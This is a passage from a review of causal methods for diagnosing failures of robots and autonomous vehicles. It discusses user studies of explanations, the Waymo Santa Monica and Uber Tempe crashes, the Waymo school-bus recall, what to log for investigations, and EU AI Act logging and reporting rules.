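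The decisive test also relies on a combination the policy would never produce, a slow robot with an idle drive, because the drive always switches on when the robot slows down. Each value may be realistic on its own, but the realizability condition covers only the values of the changed components, not their combination with the frozen ones. Ko acknowledges this weakness and accepts that such verdicts become weaker as the altered run moves further from the real one.

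In a real VLA policy, the investigator would also have to find the suppressor and its backup among millions of candidates. The paper contains no experiments on such policies, and it assumes a deterministic simulator that can reproduce the incident. If the incident happened on a physical robot, the investigator would first have to reconstruct it in simulation.

Even if a search did return an answer, engineers could not easily check it, because they rarely know which components of a trained network caused a failure. Ko proposes training policies with planted faults and backups, so that researchers can test whether a method finds them. These faults would have to resemble those that arise in ordinary training, since a method might easily find an artificial switch but miss a fault spread over hundreds of features.

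## Do these methods help people investigate real failures?

A correct causal model helps an investigator only if they can understand its output and use it to find the fault and choose a repair. Few researchers have tested causal explanations on people, and those few used games and simulators in which they controlled what went wrong. Real accidents are harder to learn from because nobody knows the cause in advance.

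### Predicting what an agent will do next

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested causal explanations on 120 people who watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II. The researchers drew the causal graph by hand, with nine variables and four actions, and learned only the sizes of the effects from the agent's experience.

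To explain why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the method traces the causal chain from each action to the agent's goals and reports where the two chains differ. In the example, the agent has one supply depot, and the model calculates that barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The participant reads that more supply depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

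The researchers divided the participants evenly into four groups. After seeing example clips, each person watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| List of variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 |

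Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations learned very little. People given abstract causal explanations scored significantly higher than those in both non-causal conditions, but people given detailed causal explanations did not. When the researchers gave no credit for "I don't know", the mean scores corresponded to 68% correct predictions with abstract causal explanations and 53% with no explanations. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

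Predicting an agent's behaviour is a different task from finding out why it failed. The method also assumes that the agent chooses actions that serve its goals. If a fault made the agent build supply depots, the explanation would still present the depots as desirable, and a participant could learn to predict the faulty behaviour without noticing the fault.

### Finding a planted cause

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a failure investigation. It adds a reverse world model to an agent based on DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. The reverse model receives the recorded steps in reverse order, so it learns to predict the earlier state from the later one and the action between them.

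Suppose a user wanted the agent to pick up a cup, but the agent walked past it. The agent's ordinary world model predicts the state after picking up the cup, and the reverse model works back from there to a state in which the agent would have picked it up. The user sees this earlier state as an image and can compare it with the real scene.

In the study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen with made-up recipes. Before each of the four failures, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked one object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them, chosen at random, also saw the reverse model's images. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 6% chance of being correct on both.

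| What the researchers changed | Correct with the images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

This is good evidence that the images helped in this setting. The differences are large, the assignment was random, and the people who saw the images took no longer to answer.

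It is less clear how much the reverse model contributed. The researchers trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. The images therefore probably resembled that layout, and comparing them with the real scene would reveal the planted change. A third group shown ordinary snapshots from a successful run might have done just as well.

The researchers also made sure that one of the snapshots showed the moment the agent left the best route. In a real incident, the investigator would have to find that moment, and many harmless details of the scene might also differ from the training data.

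In the hardest case, which is also the one most like causal confusion, the agent had come to depend on an object unrelated to the task. Even with the images, 27 of 37 people failed to identify the object. People may tend to rule out objects that seem irrelevant, which is a reason to test such objects by experiment instead of relying on a viewer's judgement.

The people who saw the images reported less mental effort and more trust in the agent. The added trust is hard to count as a benefit, because they had just watched the agent fail four times.

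### The nearest attempt that would have worked

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why Did I Fail?*, explain a robot's failure by finding the most similar attempt that would probably have succeeded. In one task, a robot drops a cube onto another cube. They simulated 20,000 attempts with random colours, drop heights and horizontal offsets, and learned a Bayesian network from the results, which is a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. The graph had arrows to success from the height and the offsets but not from the colours. Because they set these values at random, the arrows represent causal effects within the simulator.

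The method divides the height into seven intervals and each offset into five. After a failure, it changes one variable by one interval, then tries larger changes, until the predicted chance of success exceeds 80%. It then explains the failure by the difference between the original values and the changed ones. For example, the robot may report that it released the cube too high and too far to the right.

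Several changes may work equally well. In one example, the robot released the cube 4.5 to 5.9 cm above the lower one and 0.6 to 1.8 cm off centre. Releasing it either one interval lower or one interval closer to the centre would have been enough. The method reports whichever change it finds first, so whether the explanation gives the height or the offset as the cause depends on the order in which the program tries the variables. Listing both would be more useful to an engineer, who may find one easier to correct.

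Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared the predictions with 180 real attempts on each of two robots. They scored the agreement between predicted and observed success rates at 71% for one robot and 69% for the other, and at 72% in a second task, dropping a ball into a container. These scores don't show how often an explanation was right. The model also overestimated success for high drops. In the example above, the lower height it suggested is still 3.2 to 4.5 cm, but success in the real tests began to fall at around 2 or 3.5 cm. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

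*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robot explanation methods, classifies this method as interventional. That seems right, because the network predicts how attempts of a certain kind usually turn out and does not infer the noise in the attempt that failed. The review places only three of the nine approaches it compares at the counterfactual level.

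Explaining a single decision is easier when engineers know the robot's decision rule. Love, Andriella and Alenyà study robots controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions (*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, 2025). The robot saves snapshots of the tree and of its own surroundings as it works. Their program turns the tree into a causal model and searches for changes that would have led to a different decision.

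In one example, a robot runs a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. The program explains that the robot stopped because its estimate of the user's frustration was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below it would have repeated the sequence. A neural network has no such list of conditions to convert into a causal model, so an investigator would have to rerun it with altered inputs, which requires a record of the original inputs.

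The wording of an explanation also affects how people judge it. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of behaviour trees harder to understand and less trustworthy than those from fixed templates. This matters for methods such as MIND, which uses a language model to write its failure notes.

### Letting the robot use the diagnosis

A robot can also use a diagnosis to choose its next attempt without involving a person. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated robot that carries a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a table. Each plan has five parameters: two coordinates for where the robot stands at the counter, two for where it stands at the table, and which arm it uses.

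If a simulated test rejects the plan, an ordinary planner draws another at random. The causal version works as follows:

1. Check whether the rejected values lie within the range of the training data. If they all lie outside it, make no correction.
2. Name one parameter as the main cause of the rejection.
3. Move that parameter to a range that the model recommends, and draw the others to fit it.
4. Test the corrected plan once. If it fails too, return to random draws.

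The researchers ran 5,000 tasks with each version, using an accurate planner and then one they had deliberately made worse:

| | Accurate, random retries | Accurate, causal retries | Degraded, random retries | Degraded, causal retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 97 | 87 | 4,280 | 2,674 |
| Average attempts per recovery | 2.04 | 1.02 | 2.86 | 1.13 |
| Average seconds per recovery | 24.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 | 16.3 |
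| Tasks completed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,997 | 5,000 |

The drop from 97 to 87 failed attempts could be due to chance, but the results for the degraded planner clearly show faster recovery. They don't show that the method identified the right cause. The researchers fitted the model only to 1,742 successful runs, and the detailed version of the diagnosis picks the parameter whose value is least probable under the model.

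An unusual value may be harmless. Suppose the robot used its right arm in 95% of successful runs, and the test rejects a left-handed plan because the robot would stand too close to a wall. The method could wrongly identify the arm as the cause. The retry might still succeed, because it draws a new standing position along with the arm. A fairer evaluation of the diagnosis would compare the method with a version that corrects a randomly chosen parameter in the same way. If both recovered equally fast, the benefit would come from moving towards familiar values rather than from finding the cause.

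Vasantakumaar and colleagues tested only one task with positional parameters and have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

### Causes in recorded traffic

Road accidents often involve several drivers reacting to each other. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) tries to identify these reactions in recordings of real traffic. To test whether car A slowed down because car B changed lanes, the method infers from A's choice how much its driver valued speed, a safe distance and other goals. It then plans A's next action twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a simulation where B stays in its lane. If the two plans differ enough, the method attributes A's action to B's lane change.

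The researchers evaluated the method on 115 scenes from German highways. Nobody had recorded which drivers influenced each other, so the researchers assumed that two cars close together in the same lane influenced each other and that the other selected cars did not. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but it means the scores measure agreement with this rule about position.

The inferred motives are uncertain too, because the method estimates them from a single action. A driver who braked gently may have wanted a smooth ride or may not have seen the hazard. These explanations imply different reactions in the altered scene, which would matter a great deal when investigating a crash.

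### A child hit by a driverless car

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released a preliminary account in March, while it was still investigating the probable cause.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She quickly crossed the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The account draws on footage from a school surveillance camera and the Waymo car's cameras.

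The company gives further details in Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), and claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at a much higher speed. The main statements have different kinds of support:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The girl came out between two stopped cars | Video, according to the NTSB |
| The car was travelling at 17 mph | Reported by both the NTSB and Waymo |
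| The car slowed to under 6 mph before contact | Reported by Waymo; the NTSB's account gives no impact speed |
| A fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph | Calculated with a model that Waymo calls peer-reviewed but does not name |
| The human would have approached in the same way | Assumed, since Waymo compares drivers in the "same situation" |

The 14 mph figure is a counterfactual, so it depends on the model of the human driver as well as on the recordings. If both drivers brake steadily at 7 m/s², a plausible rate for a hard stop on a dry road, reacting only 0.3 seconds later turns a 6 mph impact into a 14 mph one. To check Waymo's claim, an investigator would need to know the model's reaction time, its braking strength and when the simulated driver could first see the girl.

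Waymo's choice of a fully attentive driver makes the comparison more demanding in one respect, since many real drivers are distracted. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that a careful human would have driven more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. With steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount. On Waymo's figures, that amount is

17² − 6² = 253

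A car that began braking equally hard at the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if its initial speed was at most √253, or about 15.9 mph. The human in Waymo's comparison reacts later, so they would have had to drive even slower to stop in time. This calculation is rough because real braking takes time to build up, but it shows that the car might have avoided the collision by approaching just over 1 mph slower.

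The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, so the car was not speeding there. But according to the NTSB, the collision happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation. Its notice, NHTSA (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during school drop-off. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the agency as examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in these circumstances. This question includes the car's behaviour before the girl appeared, which Waymo's comparison takes as given. The car could have been going too fast even if Waymo is right about how a human would have reacted.

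To help settle this, investigators could measure how fast people drive past the same school at drop-off time when a queue blocks their view. If attentive drivers typically slow to 12 mph there, a comparison that starts at 17 mph leaves out an important precaution they take.

### When several people and systems could have prevented a crash

NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes a completed investigation of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, that shows how official investigators choose among causes. On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road.

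The board's final report, published in 2019, used data from the vehicle's driving system. The system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it failed to predict her path correctly. Once it detected the emergency, it also held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber, the developer, had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms.

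The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

Under the definitions discussed earlier, both the driver's inattention and the system's errors could be actual causes, if correcting either would have prevented the crash. The board's choice of a main cause also reflects what each was supposed to do, since Uber relied on the driver to step in when the experimental system failed. The detailed findings are more useful for repairs than the probable cause, because an engineer who read only the probable cause might improve driver supervision and leave the classification fault in place.

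Ordinary video could show that the car didn't brake in time, but not the classification errors. Investigators needed the system's internal record to learn that it had detected the pedestrian and predicted her path incorrectly.

### A software repair as a test of the diagnosis

Repairing a suspected fault is an intervention, so the outcome is evidence about the diagnosis. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past school buses with flashing red lights. The company said it had finished updating the software in November. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after the update, and opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

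The repair may have targeted the wrong fault, or corrected one cause while another continued to produce the same behaviour. But investigators can't conclude from the number of incidents alone that the repair had no effect. Suppose the cars illegally passed 10 buses in 1,000 encounters before the update and 15 in 3,000 encounters afterwards. Most of the incidents would have followed the repair, even though the rate had halved from 1% to 0.5%. Investigators therefore need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses, including the times they behaved correctly.

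Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This figure needs the same correction, especially because part of the period fell in the summer holidays, when school buses make fewer trips.

The NTSB is also investigating some of these events, including one in Austin, Texas, on January 12 in which six vehicles passed a stopped school bus (NTSB, 2026). Comparing such a case with similar encounters in which the cars waited could help identify what the software responded to. Replaying the encounters with the old and new software would test this more directly, but would be possible only if the company had kept both versions and the original sensor data.

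### What to record before anything goes wrong

An investigator can't go back and collect a missing signal, so engineers have to decide in advance what to record. For a learned policy, the most useful items are:

| Item | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the policy received them, including its memory | Rerun the decision and test which inputs affected it |
| Commanded and executed actions, separately | Distinguish a bad choice from a faulty brake or motor |
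| Probabilities the policy gave to its possible actions | Estimate the effects of other actions and find those it never tried |
| Exact version of the model, software and settings | Test the policy that failed instead of a later version |
| Random seeds | Reproduce the policy's random choices |
| Commands from people, with times from the same clock | Establish who or what acted first |

The inputs need to include any delay and processing. If a camera image reached the policy 0.2 seconds late, a car at 17 mph would have travelled about 1.5 m by then. An investigator who tested the policy on the original video, without the delay, might find that it braked correctly. Leaving out a signal that the policy used can also reverse the apparent effect of an action, as the friction-sensor example showed.

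Logging both commands and executed actions would make the fault easier to identify in the earlier example, where a robot sometimes brakes softly when commanded to brake hard. When the investigator knew only the outcome, one overrun raised the probability of a fault from 10% to 15%. If the log shows a command to brake hard and a sensor reading of a soft stop, the investigator can identify the fault from a single run, provided the sensor works.

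Action probabilities show whether the policy strongly preferred the action it took. If it gave soft braking a probability of 0.55 and hard braking 0.45, the robot could easily have braked hard in the same situation. If soft braking was a mistake and had a probability of 0.99, the policy itself needs attention.

Reusing a random seed reproduces the policy's choices but not physical conditions such as dust on the floor. Even with the same seed, rounding on parallel hardware can make calculations differ slightly, and these differences can grow over a long run. Before replaying a failure, engineers should check that the stored model and inputs reproduce the logged commands from a few ordinary runs.

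Recording everything would take a lot of storage, since a camera that produces 30 images a second at 1 MB each fills 108 GB an hour. Engineers could instead keep only the most recent minute, which takes 1.8 GB, and save it permanently after an incident. They would also need random samples from ordinary operation for comparison. Since the decisive mistake may have come more than a minute before the failure, they should keep smaller signals, such as speeds and commands, for much longer.

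### What the law requires

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA. Waymo contacted the agency on the day of the Santa Monica collision and, according to NHTSA, filed its required report five days later. Reporting a crash takes much less work than preserving everything needed to replay it.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. But Article 12 lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, so it does not expressly require action probabilities or random seeds.

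Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The provider can't wait for a complete causal explanation before reporting.

The provider must also investigate, but before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the policy or replacing its software could do this if the provider kept no copy of the original. The safest course is to preserve the failed version and its records first and test possible repairs on a copy.

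The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain regulated products. Cars mostly fall outside these rules because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval laws, so a European investigator of a crash like the one in Santa Monica could not rely on the AI Act to guarantee the necessary records.
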